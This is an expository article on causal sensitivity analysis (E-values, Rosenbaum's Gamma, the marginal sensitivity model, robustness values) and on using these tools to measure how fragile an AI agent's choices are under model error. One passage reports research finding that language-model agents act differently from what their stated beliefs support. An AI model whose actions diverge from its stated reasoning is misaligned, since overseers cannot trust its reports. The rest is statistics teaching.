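# Using causal sensitivity analysis to measure how fragile an AI agent's decisions are

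## What it means for a finding or a choice to be fragile

Causal sensitivity analysis is a set of statistical methods for judging how much a causal finding depends on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data. A researcher who finds that a drug lowers the death rate, for example, usually has to assume that no unrecorded factor made patients both more likely to take the drug and more likely to survive. Sensitivity analysis lets the researcher calculate how much hidden bias would overturn the finding. An artificial intelligence (AI) agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal. It predicts what its actions will do and picks the one with the best prediction. Those predictions may be wrong, so we can similarly ask how much error would overturn the choice. A finding or a choice is fragile if a small error is enough to overturn it.

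### Confounding

Peng Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) works through hospital records on two treatments for kidney stones, open surgery and a small puncture. The puncture had the higher overall success rate, at 83 per cent (289 of 350 patients) against 78 per cent (273 of 350) for open surgery. Yet open surgery succeeded more often both among patients with small stones (93 per cent against 87) and among those with large stones (73 per cent against 69). Its overall rate was lower because large stones are harder to treat by either method, and 77 per cent of patients with large stones had open surgery, compared with 24 per cent of those with small stones.

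Stone size is a confounder, a variable that influences both the treatment and the outcome. An analyst can correct for it if it was recorded. The usual correction, which *Causal Confirmation Measures* applies to the same records, weights each treatment's success rate in each stone-size group by that group's share of all patients. The corrected success rate is about 83 per cent for open surgery and 78 per cent for the other treatment, almost exactly the reverse of the original figures.

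Suppose nobody had recorded the size of the stones. Stone size would then be a hidden confounder, the puncture would still look better, and adding thousands of patients would not correct the mistake. The analyst could still work out how strong an unrecorded variable would have to be to cancel the puncture's lead of just under five points. Stone size changes the chance of success by about 19 points. A hidden variable with the same effect would cancel the lead if the harder cases made up a share of the surgery group about 24 points larger than their share of the puncture group. Large stones actually made up 75 per cent of the surgery group and 23 per cent of the puncture group. This difference of 52 points is more than twice what was needed to cancel the lead, which is why the finding reversed instead of just disappearing. The E-value and related statistical tools apply the same reasoning more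 generally.

### Choosing from a model

In the usual theory of rational choice, an agent gives each possible outcome of an action a probability and a utility (a number for how good it is). The action's expected utility is the sum of each outcome's probability times its utility, and the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. In *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, Watson and Holmes (2015) state this rule equivalently as minimising expected loss, and ask what happens when the probabilities come from a model that the statistician knows to be wrong.

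Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, apply the rule to AI systems. They consider an agent that maximises expected utility under its own model of the world, and they see no reason in principle to expect that model to match reality. The agent's model here is the set of probabilities it assigns to the outcomes of its actions, whether stated or implied by its behaviour. Model error is the difference between those probabilities and the true ones.

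An agent looks after a pump that has stopped working. It can fit a new seal (repair A) or clean the valve (repair B). Its model gives repair A a 0.70 chance of success and repair B a 0.60 chance. A working pump is worth 1, a broken one is worth 0, and the repairs cost the same, so the expected utilities are 0.70 and 0.60, and the agent fits the seal. Bellot and colleagues call the difference in expected utility between two actions the preference gap, which here is 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10. The agent prefers repair A if the gap is positive, is indifferent if it is zero, and prefers repair B if it is negative.

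Real agents only loosely maximise expected utility. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) applies the expected-utility formula to language models but warns that exact maximisation may be too strict a description of them. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes tests of an agent in a text version of a grid world, where the researchers knew the best action at every step. It reports a gap between the agent's actions and those its internal states and stated beliefs supported. Any calculation from an agent's model therefore applies to the choice the model supports, which may not be the choice the agent makes. An agent that does not act on its own model can choose badly even if the model has no errors.

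### The tipping value

The question about findings and the question about choices share a form. There is a base conclusion. There is a set of alternative worlds, each with a size that records how much error it would take for that world to be the true one. And there is a tipping value, the smallest size at which the conclusion can change:

tipping value = the smallest size of error among the worlds in which the base conclusion fails

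*Bayesian Sensitivity of Causal Inference Estimators under Evidence-Based Priors* (Dhawan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) lays out what fragility means for a causal finding. The analyst starts with an assumed value (such as no hidden confounding), a space of other possible values, a measure of how far each lies from the assumed one, and a threshold the effect has to clear. The worst case is the nearest alternative at which the effect no longer clears the threshold. Watson and Holmes do much the same for decisions. They draw a neighbourhood of alternative models around the one in use and find the largest radius, C*, at which one action still beats its rivals under every model inside.

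For the pump, the size of an error is the most that either success probability can be off, in either direction. In the worst case for a given size, repair A's probability falls by that amount and repair B's rises by it. At 0.02 the probabilities are 0.68 and 0.62, so repair A is still better. At 0.05 both are 0.65, and any further error makes repair B the better choice. The tipping value is therefore 0.05, half the preference gap. *An Irreducible Quantum Advantage in Aligning World Models with Reality* (2026) gives the general rule that a perturbation of up to half the gap between the best action and its closest competitor cannot change which action is best.

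Now suppose the agent has cleaned this valve a thousand times, so its prediction for repair B is beyond doubt. Only its prediction for repair A can be wrong, and the tipping value doubles to 0.10. The choice and the predictions haven't changed, so a tipping value means little until the analyst has said which predictions could be wrong.

How fragile a choice is depends as much on the gap between the predicted values of the best two actions as on the model's accuracy. If the predictions are 0.61 and 0.60, an error of 0.005 in each, in opposite directions, is enough for a tie. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that an arbitrarily small error in a learned model can reverse the ranking of actions. It also proves that a model can be as wrong as the paper's distance measure allows and still give the exact value of every policy, or rule for choosing an action in each situation.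 The pump agent's model might predict repair times very badly, but if time doesn't affect utility, those errors don't affect the choice. Judging whether a decision is fragile therefore requires comparing the model's error with the chosen action's advantage over the alternatives, not just measuring predictive accuracy.

### How far the two questions match

| | Causal finding | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|
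| Base conclusion | The puncture works better than open surgery | Repair A is better than repair B |
| Quantity behind it | Estimated effect, just under 5 points | Preference gap, 0.10 |
| Where it fails | Null value (no effect) | Point of indifference (no gap) |
| What may be wrong | A hidden confounder | Model error |
| Tipping value | A 24-point imbalance in a variable worth 19 points | An error of 0.05 in each probability |

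The match is exact if the agent learned its 0.70 and 0.60 from records of past repairs in which technicians had reserved new seals for the newer pumps. Pump age is then a hidden confounder, the model error is confounding bias, and the kidney-stone calculation applies unchanged.

In other respects, the analogy between confounding and model error is looser. A confounder biases an estimate through its influence on the treatment and the outcome, so an analyst who can limit the strength of both influences can limit the bias. Model error in general has no such known route, since the probabilities may be wrong for any reason, or the error may not be in the probabilities at all.

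The fragility may lie in the causal structure. Bellot and colleagues describe a medical AI that chooses between two treatments to maximise an outcome score, which blood pressure also affects. They construct two causal models that agree on everything the AI could observe in training. In both, treatment 1 succeeds 60 per cent of the time and treatment 0 succeeds 40 per cent of the time, so an analyst who compared the models on the training data would find no distance between them. Then the patients start taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Under one model, treatment 1 now wins by 0.80 to 0.20, a preference gap of 0.60. Under the other, it loses by 0.40 to 0.80, a gap of −0.40.

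The agent's model may also leave out a possible outcome. If a new seal can burst the pipe, but the model contains only "pump works" and "pump does not work", then changing the two success probabilities cannot represent that danger. Suppose a burst pipe has a utility of −20 and repair A's chance of success stays at 0.70. If 5 in every 1,000 attempts at repair A burst the pipe, the expected loss is 0.005 × 20 = 0.10, which cancels the whole gap. Watson and Holmes call a problem "D-open" when the true model lies outside the decision maker's knowledge, and they use the statistician Leonard Savage's phrase "small world" for the limited set of states that enter a decision. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) applies the idea to AI, arguing that an agent can represent only a certain class of world models and that if the truth is outside that class, even the best-fitting model in it is some distance from the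 truth.

An agent's utilities can be wrong too. *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) defines a "stability radius" as how far an agent's goal can shift, with its probabilities held fixed, before the best action changes. The radius is zero at an exact tie and infinite when one action is best whatever the goal. For the pump, an overlooked extra cost of 0.10 for repair A would make the agent indifferent even if both predictions were exactly right, and a tipping value for errors in probability would not reveal this.

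### How wrong, and how likely to be wrong

A tipping value does not measure how reliable the agent is. The tipping value for the two repairs is 0.05 whether the agent's figures rest on ten past attempts at each repair or on ten thousand. With ten attempts, chance alone would typically put the figure for repair A off by about 0.15, three times the tipping value. With ten thousand, the typical chance error is about 0.005, but a hidden confounder could still shift the figures by more than 0.05, because confounding does not shrink with more records.

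Dhawan and colleagues report the two quantities separately in a study of how two diabetes drugs, semaglutide and tirzepatide, affect weight loss. They draw alternative outcome rates at random, with all possible values equally likely, and count how often the finding reverses. They also score how close the reversing alternatives are to the assumed rates, on a scale where 1 means no distance. When they vary the rates for women on tirzepatide, 95 per cent of the draws reverse the finding, but the score of 0.32 means that reversal takes a large departure from the assumed rates. For women on semaglutide, only 3 per cent of the draws reverse it, but the score of 0.97 means that a very small departure can be enough.

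The word "fragility" already has a use in AI research. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, define it as the likelihood that a perturbation flips a model's verdict. They gave four language models 2,939 everyday moral dilemmas from an internet forum and then altered the wording. Surface edits flipped 7.5 per cent of the verdicts, little more than the models' ordinary inconsistency between runs, while retelling the story from another point of view flipped 24.3 per cent. These percentages measure how often a chosen set of edits flips a verdict, but not how large an error the verdict can withstand.

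No standard score of that kind exists for AI agents. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve metrics and applies them to 15 models. It measures robustness by running the tasks under normal conditions and again with tool failures, rearranged data or reworded instructions, then dividing the second accuracy by the first. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) also treats robustness as the change in performance under such disturbances. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveys the metrics in use and finds no standardised repository of methods for evaluating agents' characteristics; the general robustness measures it lists are success rates under perturbation. An agent could score perfectly on all these measures and still choose repair A by a margin of 0.001. The pump's tipping value of 0.05 was constructed by analogy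 with causal inference, and any agent score built the same way would be too.

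## How causal inference measures the hidden bias needed to overturn a finding

Statisticians have calculated tipping values for causal findings since 1959, in a field that grew out of an argument about cigarettes. Their methods differ mainly in whether they express the strength of a hidden confounder as a risk ratio, an odds ratio or a share of variance.

### Cornfield's argument about smoking

In 1958 Hammond and Horn published counts of lung cancer in an American population. *A First Course in Causal Inference* gives them as 397 cases among 78,954 smokers and 51 among 108,829 non-smokers, or about 503 and 47 per 100,000. The risk ratio, which is the smokers' rate divided by the non-smokers' rate, is 10.73. A risk ratio of 1 would mean no association.

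However, nobody had assigned people to smoke at random. The statistician Ronald Fisher had already objected to similar findings in 1957, arguing that a gene might make people both more likely to smoke and more likely to get lung cancer. Such a gene would be a hidden confounder, and it could produce a large risk ratio even if cigarettes were harmless.

Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues replied in *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959, reprinted in 2009) by calculating how strong such a gene would have to be. Suppose that smoking does nothing and that the gene is three times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. Even if only carriers got lung cancer, the case most favourable to Fisher, smokers would have only three times the cancer rate of non-smokers. To produce a risk ratio of 10.73, the gene would have to be at least 10.73 times as common among smokers. If 5 per cent of non-smokers carried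 it, at least 54 per cent of smokers would have to carry it. If 10 per cent of non-smokers did, the explanation would fail, because more than 100 per cent of smokers would have to be carriers.

Schlesselman showed in 1978 that a matching condition applies to the gene's link with cancer. Even if every smoker carried the gene and no non-smoker did, the risk ratio between smokers and non-smokers would only equal the ratio between carriers and non-carriers. To explain the finding, carriers must therefore have at least 10.73 times the cancer risk of non-carriers.

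This argument uses only the observed risk ratio to calculate a minimum strength for each of the confounder's two associations. Cornfield's version assumes that the confounder is either present or absent, and it covers only the case in which the treatment has no effect. The arithmetic cannot rule out such a gene. *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026) recounts that Cornfield and his co-authors also relied on the fact that nobody had identified a factor that strong.

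### The bounding factor and the E-value

A gene could meet both conditions and still fail to explain the finding. Each minimum is enough only when the other association is as strong as possible, and a real confounder is unlikely to be that extreme in both associations. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, worked out how the two associations combine.

The association between the exposure and the hidden confounder, RR_EU, is how many times more common the confounder is among exposed people than among unexposed people. The association between the confounder and the outcome, RR_UD, is how many times higher the risk of the outcome is for people with the confounder than for people without it.

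The combined limit follows in a few steps if the confounder is either present or absent and the exposure has no effect. Let f be the share of exposed people who have the confounder. The share among unexposed people is then f / RR_EU. Count the risk of someone without the confounder as 1, so that the risk of someone with it is RR_UD. The average risks are:

exposed: 1 + f × (RR_UD − 1)

unexposed: 1 + (f / RR_EU) × (RR_UD − 1)

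Dividing the exposed average by the unexposed average gives the risk ratio that the confounder would create by itself. This ratio rises with f, so it is largest when every exposed person has the confounder. Setting f to 1 and simplifying gives the bounding factor:

B = (RR_EU × RR_UD) / (RR_EU + RR_UD − 1)

The bounding factor B is the largest risk ratio that confounding of a given strength can produce when the exposure has no effect. Ding and VanderWeele prove that the true risk ratio is at least the observed one divided by B, whether or not the exposure has an effect. A gene with both associations at 10.73 just meets the 1959 and 1978 conditions and has a bounding factor of 5.63. Since the observed risk ratio for smoking is also 10.73, the true one would still be at least 10.73 / 5.63 = 1.91.

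The E-value turns this limit on two associations into a single number. It is the strength at which a confounder could just explain away the finding if both of its associations were equally strong. Call that common strength x and the observed risk ratio RR. Setting B equal to RR gives:

x² / (2x − 1) = RR

x² − 2 × RR × x + RR = 0

x = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

The quadratic equation's second solution, with a minus sign before the square root, is never above 1, so it cannot describe a confounder that raises the risk. For an observed risk ratio of 3.6, the square root of 3.6 × 2.6 is 3.06, so the E-value is 3.6 + 3.06 = 6.66. For smoking, the E-value is 20.95, nearly twice the minimum that Cornfield's argument gives.

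If both associations are below the E-value, the confounder cannot explain away the finding. If only one is below, the confounder may still explain it away, as in the kidney-stone records. The puncture's overall success rate was 1.06 times that of open surgery, which gives an E-value of 1.31. Small stones were 3.1 times as common in the puncture group, and patients with small stones succeeded up to 1.27 times as often as patients with large ones. Although 1.27 is below the E-value, the bounding factor for 3.1 and 1.27 is 1.17, which exceeds 1.06. The true ratio could therefore be as low as 1.06 divided by 1.17, or about 0.9, and the corrected success rates give a ratio of 0.94.

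An estimate also carries chance error, which analysts usually express as a 95 per cent confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data. The interval for the smoking study runs from 8.02 to 14.36. To find how much confounding would make the interval include 1, the analyst applies the same formula to the limit nearer to 1. Here that limit is 8.02, which gives an E-value of 15.52. If the interval already includes 1, no confounding is needed and the E-value for the limit is 1. If the risk ratio is below 1, meaning the exposure seems to protect people, the analyst first replaces each ratio with its reciprocal.

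The estimate and its interval can have different tipping values. Ding and VanderWeele give the example of a risk ratio of 2.1 with an interval from 1.4 to 3.1. A confounder with associations of 2.5 and 3.5 has a bounding factor of 1.75. Dividing by this factor lowers the estimate to 1.20 and the lower limit to 0.8, so the interval would include 1 and the finding would no longer be statistically significant. Collecting more data would narrow the interval and bring the two E-values closer together, but it would not raise the E-value for the estimate.

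"Without assumptions" in the paper's title refers to its result about how strong a confounder must be to explain away a finding. The result applies to one confounder or many, with any number of levels, even if the exposure affects people with and without the confounder differently. It holds only if the recorded covariates and the hidden confounders together account for all the confounding. Measurement error and selection bias are separate problems. An analyst who claims that no confounder stronger than 2 exists is making an assumption they can't check against the data.

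The method works best with yes-or-no outcomes and risk ratios. It also works with odds ratios when the outcome is rare, because the two ratios are then almost equal. VanderWeele, Mathur and Chen (2018), in *Outcome-wide longitudinal designs for causal inference*, propose that researchers always report the E-value. The E-value is a threshold for the strength of confounding, not a probability. *A Bayesian Reinterpretation of Cornfield-Type Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) develops a version that estimates how likely confounding is to exceed that threshold.

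### Rosenbaum's Gamma for matched pairs

Researchers often pair each person who received a treatment with an untreated person of the same age, sex and other recorded covariates. In 1987 the statistician Paul Rosenbaum introduced a sensitivity analysis for such studies. The analysis uses a parameter called Gamma to limit only the hidden confounder's link with treatment.

Gamma limits how much the odds of treatment can differ between two people with the same recorded covariates. The odds are the probability of treatment divided by the probability of no treatment, so a probability of 0.75 means odds of 3. If Gamma is 1, nothing hidden affects who gets the treatment. If Gamma is 2, one of the two people may have up to twice the odds of the other.

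Suppose the two members of a pair have probabilities of treatment p₁ and p₂, and that exactly one of them received it. It was the first member with probability:

p₁(1 − p₂) / [p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)]

Dividing the top and bottom by (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) turns this into o₁ / (o₁ + o₂), where o₁ and o₂ are the odds for the two members. With equal odds the result is one half, so the treatment fell within each pair as if by the toss of a coin. If o₁ is at most Gamma times o₂, the result is at most:

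Gamma / (1 + Gamma)

By the same reasoning, it is at least 1 / (1 + Gamma). If Gamma is 2, then instead of being fair, the coin may land on one side up to two thirds of the time.

The sign test is a simple way to use this bound. Suppose the treated member did better in 70 of 100 pairs. The test starts by assuming that the treatment makes no difference to anyone, so the same member of each pair would have done better whichever one was treated. A pair then counts in favour of the treatment only if that member happened to be the one treated. If a fair coin decided who was treated, we would expect 50 such pairs, with a standard deviation of 5. A count of 70 is four standard deviations higher and very unlikely to arise by chance.

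A hidden confounder could make whichever member of a pair was going to do better more likely to receive the treatment. In the worst case, it does this in every pair, as strongly as Gamma permits. The number of favourable pairs then follows a binomial distribution with 100 trials and a probability of Gamma / (1 + Gamma).

| Gamma | Worst-case probability in each pair | Expected favourable pairs | Probability of 70 or more |
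|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 50.0 | 0.00004 |
| 1.2 | 0.55 | 54.5 | 0.001 |
| 1.4 | 0.58 | 58.3 | 0.01 |
| 1.6 | 0.62 | 61.5 | 0.05 |
| 1.8 | 0.64 | 64.3 | 0.14 |

A result is usually called statistically significant if it would arise by chance less than 5 per cent of the time. The finding therefore stops being significant at a Gamma of about 1.6. If one member of a pair had a 50 per cent chance of treatment, a hidden difference that gave the other a 62 per cent chance would be enough to overturn the finding, provided that the member with the higher chance was also the one who was going to do better.

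The figure of 1.6 allows for chance as well as bias. With 700 favourable pairs out of 1,000, it would take a bias of about 2.1 to overturn the finding. As the number of pairs grew with the proportion unchanged, that value would approach 70 / 30 = 2.33, a limit statisticians call the design sensitivity. At that limit, bias alone accounts for the whole surplus of favourable pairs.

The same method works with tests that take account of how much better one member of a pair did than the other. *A First Course in Causal Inference* applies one to the LaLonde data, a standard data set on a job-training programme. With no hidden bias, the probability of getting a result this large by chance is 0.002. That probability rises to 0.011 at a Gamma of 1.1 and reaches 0.05 at about 1.23, so the finding is quite fragile. *confoundvis* (2026), which presents software for sensitivity analysis, gives a much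 higher tipping value of 3.87 for a study of welders.

Gamma limits only how strongly the confounder is associated with treatment, not how strongly it affects the outcome. In the worst case, the confounder determines which member of each pair does better. The E-value instead divides the strength needed to overturn a finding between the confounder's associations with treatment and outcome.

### The marginal sensitivity model

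Many studies have no matched pairs, and a significance test does not give the average outcome under each treatment. A common way to estimate these averages is to weight each person by 1 divided by the probability that they would receive the treatment they got. If only a quarter of similar people got the same treatment, that person has a weight of 4 and counts as four people in the average.

The analyst can calculate these probabilities only from recorded covariates. If a hidden confounder also influenced who got which treatment, the true probabilities are different and the weights are wrong. The marginal sensitivity model, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan proposed in 2006, limits how wrong they can be. Its sensitivity parameter, Lambda, bounds how far a person's odds of treatment can shift once the hidden confounder is known:

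1 / Lambda ≤ (odds given recorded covariates and the confounder) / (odds given recorded covariates alone) ≤ Lambda

The limits on the weights follow directly. A weight is 1 divided by a probability, which is the same as 1 plus 1 divided by the odds. If p is the probability calculated from the recorded covariates, the correct weight must lie between:

1 + (1 − p) / (p × Lambda) and 1 + Lambda × (1 − p) / p

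With p at 0.5 and Lambda at 2, the usual weight is 2 and the correct one could be anything from 1.5 to 3. With p at 0.1, the usual weight is 10 and the range is 5.5 to 19. The same amount of hidden bias can therefore distort estimates more when few people received the treatment.

Suppose 200 similar patients each had a 50 per cent chance of receiving treatment A and otherwise received treatment B. Of the 100 who received A, 70 recovered, compared with 60 of the 100 who received B. These are the same success rates that the pump agent's model gives for its two repairs. Without hidden confounding, all the weights would be 2, and the estimated recovery rates would be 0.70 for A and 0.60 for B.

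When Lambda is 2, the weights of the 100 patients on treatment A must still add up to 200, because those patients represent all 200. The recovery rate is lowest when the 30 who did not recover have the maximum weight of 3. Their weights then total 90, which leaves 110 for the 70 who did recover, or about 1.57 each, which is within the permitted range. The lowest rate is therefore 110 / 200 = 0.55. The rate is highest when the 30 have the minimum weight of 1.5. Their weights then total 45, which leaves 155 for the others, so the highest rate is 155 / 200 = 0.775. The same method gives a range from 0.45 to 0.70 for treatment B. Since the ranges overlap, hidden bias of this strength could reverse the finding.

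Leaving aside chance error, the tipping value for this comparison is a Lambda of about 1.33, where the two ranges first touch. At that value, the lowest rate for treatment A and the highest rate for treatment B are both 0.65, the same rate at which the two repairs tied.

Deriving a range instead of a single value is called partial identification. If Lambda is 1, each range shrinks to the ordinary estimate. With no limit on Lambda, the data determine only each person's result under the treatment they received. The recovery rate under treatment A could then be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.85, and the difference between treatments anywhere from −0.45 to 0.55. For a yes-or-no outcome, this unrestricted range for the difference always has a width of 1 and includes zero. *A First Course in Causal Inference* describes such worst-case bounds, associated with the economist Charles Manski, and notes that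 they are often too wide to be useful.

Lambda and Gamma both limit the odds of treatment, but Gamma compares two people with the same recorded covariates, while Lambda compares one person with the average for everyone who has those covariates. Suppose that neither treatment works and that a hidden trait determines who recovers. The trait must then be present in 70 of the patients on treatment A and 60 of those on treatment B. The odds of receiving treatment A were 70 / 60 = 1.17 for people with the trait and 30 / 40 = 0.75 for people without it, and the average odds were 1. Lambda is the largest departure from this average, 1 / 0.75 = 1.33, and Gamma is the ratio between the two groups, 1.17 / 0.75 = 1.56.

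If Gamma bounds the odds ratio between any two people, Lambda never needs to be larger than Gamma, because the average lies between the extremes. But if Lambda bounds how far each person's odds can be from the average, the odds of any two people can differ by a factor of up to Lambda squared. Readers who confuse the two parameters can therefore considerably misjudge how much bias is allowed.

Like Gamma, Lambda does not limit the confounder's effect on the outcome. The model requires that every patient had some chance of each treatment and that the analyst estimates the recorded probabilities well, but it gives ranges for average outcomes, such as expected utility.

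### The robustness value

Social scientists usually estimate effects by linear regression, which fits an equation that predicts the outcome from the treatment and the recorded covariates. The number multiplying the treatment, called its coefficient, is the estimated effect. Leaving out a confounder biases this coefficient, and the standard formula for the bias is a product:

bias = impact × imbalance

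The impact is how much the outcome differs with the confounder, and the imbalance is how much the confounder differs between treatment groups. The earlier kidney-stone calculation multiplied the two.

*Making sense of sensitivity* (Cinelli and Hazlett, 2020) applies the formula to a study of civilians from Darfur, in western Sudan, where government forces and an allied militia attacked villages in 2003 and 2004. The study estimates how being injured in the attacks affected people's willingness to make peace, measured by an index of attitudes that runs from 0 to 1. After adjustment for village, gender and other covariates, injured people scored 0.097 higher on average.

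A critic might suspect that people in the centre of a village were more likely to be injured and also had different political views. If injured people were 25 percentage points more likely to live in the centre, living there would have to raise the index by about 0.39 to explain the whole estimate. That seems a large effect for small villages whose centres were much like their outskirts. But this calculation is hard to repeat for confounders such as political attitudes, which have no natural unit, or for several confounders acting together.

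Cinelli and Hazlett therefore measure the confounder's strength by how much variance it explains. Variance is a measure of how much a quantity differs from person to person. The recorded covariates explain part of the variance in treatment and in outcome, and a hidden confounder might explain some of what is left over. Let R²_D be the share of leftover variance in treatment that it explains, and R²_Y the corresponding share for the outcome, after also accounting for treatment. The size of the bias is then:

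bias = standard error × √(df × R²_Y × R²_D / (1 − R²_D))

The standard error measures the estimate's typical chance error. The degrees of freedom, df, are the number of observations minus the number of terms the regression estimates.

The robustness value, RV, is the share at which the bias equals the whole estimate, if the confounder explains the same share of both variances. Substitute RV for both shares, and divide both sides by the standard error. The estimate divided by its standard error is the t-value, t, which appears in most regression tables. Writing f for |t| / √df, the equation becomes:

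f² = RV² / (1 − RV)

RV = ½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

For the Darfur estimate, *sensemakr*, a tutorial by Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett for the accompanying software, reports a t-value of 4.184 and 783 degrees of freedom. The data covered 1,276 people, but the degrees of freedom are lower because the regression had a separate term for each of several hundred villages. These figures give f² = 4.184² / 783 = 0.0224 and a robustness value of 0.139. A hidden confounder that explained 13.9 per cent of the leftover variance in both injury and attitudes could therefore reduce the estimate to zero, but one that explained less of each could not.

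Less hidden bias would be needed to make the estimate statistically insignificant. To calculate how much, the analyst subtracts the part of f that corresponds to the significance threshold, here about 0.07, and applies the same formula to the remainder. The result is 7.6 per cent, little more than half the original value.

If the confounder's associations with the treatment and the outcome differ in strength, the robustness value may not show whether it could remove the effect, and the analyst has to return to the bias formula. Cinelli and Hazlett suggest also reporting an extreme case, in which the confounder explains all the leftover variance in the outcome. It would then need to explain only 2.2 per cent of the leftover variance in injury to remove the effect. The gap between this figure and the robustness value of 13.9 per cent shows how much the required association with injury depends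 on the assumed association with the outcome.

The method makes no assumption about the confounder's distribution, but it does assume that the regression would give the right answer if it included the missing variables. The calculation is exact for a single confounder that enters the equation linearly, and it gives an upper limit on the bias when several act together, even in non-linear ways. Judging whether a 13.9 per cent confounder is plausible requires knowledge of Darfur, for example of how strongly recorded covariates such as gender predict injury.

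### One comparison in four units

We can compare the four tools, ignoring chance error, using the recovery rates of 70 in 100 for treatment A and 60 in 100 for treatment B. The risk ratio is 1.17, so the E-value is 1.61. If a hidden trait determines who recovers, Gamma is 1.56 and Lambda is 1.33. In a linear regression, treatment explains 1.1 per cent of the variance in recovery, so f² is 0.0111 and the robustness value is 10 per cent.

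The finding is equally robust whichever of these numbers the analyst reports. Lambda is lower than the E-value partly because it allows the confounder to determine the outcome completely, whereas the E-value assumes the confounder is associated equally strongly with the treatment and the outcome. The E-value also depends on which outcome the analyst counts. If the analyst counts failures instead of recoveries, the rates are 40 and 30 in 100, the risk ratio is 1.33 and the E-value rises to 2.00.

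The same thing happens with real data. *confoundvis* analyses hospital records on right heart catheterisation, in which doctors pass a tube into the heart, and finds 6.3 more deaths per 100 patients among those who had the procedure. The robustness value is 0.062 and the E-value is 1.70. A reader who didn't know the two scales could easily think these values disagreed, because one is close to zero and the other is above 1.

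| Tool | Unit | Claim it tests | Tipping value for 70 against 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-value | Risk ratio of the confounder with both treatment and outcome | The treatment changes the risk of an outcome | 1.61 |
| Rosenbaum's Gamma | Odds ratio of treatment between two people with the same recorded covariates | The treatment affects at least some people | 1.56 |
| Marginal sensitivity model (Lambda) | Odds ratio of treatment between a person and the average for the same recorded covariates | The average outcome is better under one treatment | 1.33 |
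| Robustness value | Share of leftover variance in both treatment and outcome | The treatment's regression coefficient is not zero | 10 per cent |

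## Choices learned from data with hidden confounding

Courts in the United States decide whether a defendant awaiting trial must pay bail or can go home without paying. An algorithm can learn to recommend a decision from past cases by estimating how likely each defendant is to miss the trial under either decision. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Jung, Feller and colleagues, 2018) studied this problem using 165,055 cases from a large city. Judges notice things that the records leave out, such as a defendant's demeanour. If judges release people who seem responsible without bail, and those people tend to turn up, the records make release without bail look safer than it would be for the people who had to pay.

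This algorithm's model error is confounding bias, so the causal tools apply to it directly, not just by analogy. The bias does not affect every case, because the records contain the outcome of the judge's decision and the algorithm has to predict an unobserved outcome only when it disagrees with the judge. Jung and colleagues also found that hidden confounding can distort the estimated risks while leaving the ranking of defendants by risk almost unchanged. In synthetic data modelled on the real cases, they could still build policies close to the best possible.

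### From no effect to a decision threshold

A causal study usually tests whether an effect could be zero. An agent also has to consider whether the effect is large enough to outweigh the downsides of acting, so its choice can change while the effect is still above zero.

Suppose a stalled machine recovers without help 20 per cent of the time, and in the records 40 per cent of machines recover after a reset. The risk ratio is 2.0, which gives an E-value of 2 + √2 = 3.41. Suppose also that a recovery adds 1 to utility and a reset subtracts 0.05. The reset is worthwhile only if it raises the recovery rate above 25 per cent, which is a risk ratio of 1.25.

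The true risk ratio is at least the observed one divided by the bounding factor. To bring 2.0 down to 1.25, the bounding factor has to reach 2.0 / 1.25 = 1.6. Putting 1.6 into the E-value formula in place of the risk ratio gives:

1.6 + √(1.6 × 0.6) = 2.58

A confounder whose associations both equal 3 falls between the two E-values. Its bounding factor is 1.8, so the true risk ratio could be as low as 1.11. At that value, the reset would still help, but not enough to be worth doing.

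The threshold can also be below 1. If the reset saved 0.04 by avoiding a service call, it would be worthwhile even if it lowered the recovery rate to 16 per cent, a risk ratio of 0.8. The E-value for the decision would then be 4.44, higher than the E-value for the effect.

The threshold of 1.25 may be wrong because it depends on the 20 per cent recovery rate without a reset, which comes from the same confounded records. If the true rate were 10 per cent, the reset would have to raise it to 15 per cent, a risk ratio of 1.5, and the E-value would fall to 2.00.

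The marginal sensitivity model avoids this problem because it gives a range for the average outcome of each action, and costs can be subtracted from those averages. In the earlier comparison of treatments A and B, with recovery rates of 0.70 and 0.60, the tipping value of Lambda was 1.33. If A costs 0.05 more than B, the tipping value falls to 1.15. At that value, the lowest rate for A is 0.677 and the highest rate for B is 0.627, so A's smallest possible advantage equals its extra cost.

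Phillippo and colleagues developed a similar method for treatment guidelines in 2018 and 2019, called threshold analysis. A guideline committee often has to choose among several treatments using trials that each compared only some of them. Threshold analysis calculates how far an estimate could move in either direction before the recommendation changed, and which treatment would replace the original choice. The committee then judges whether bias or chance could plausibly move the estimate that far. The method measures a shift in the estimate from any cause, much like the pump's tipping value of 0.05, whereas the E-value describes a confounder.

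### Learning a policy that allows for hidden bias

These calculations test an existing choice. In *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) account for hidden confounding while learning the policy.

Their method needs a baseline policy, usually the current standard of care, and a value of Lambda, the limit on hidden bias (which they write as Gamma). Lambda gives each past patient a range of possible weights. Together these ranges form an uncertainty set, the set of all combinations of weights the analyst considers possible. For each candidate policy, the method searches this set for the combination that makes the policy look worst compared with the baseline. The result is the policy's worst-case regret, which is how much worse than the baseline it might do. A negative worst-case regret means the policy is guaranteed to improve on the baseline. The method selects the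 policy with the lowest worst-case regret.

Treatment B is the baseline and treatment A is the candidate. With a Lambda of 1, the regret of switching to A is −0.10, the full observed advantage. With a Lambda of 1.2, A's recovery rate could be as low as 0.67 and B's as high as 0.633, so the worst-case regret is about −0.04 and switching is still certain to help. The worst-case regret reaches zero at a Lambda of 1.33 and 0.15 at a Lambda of 2, where the method keeps treatment B.

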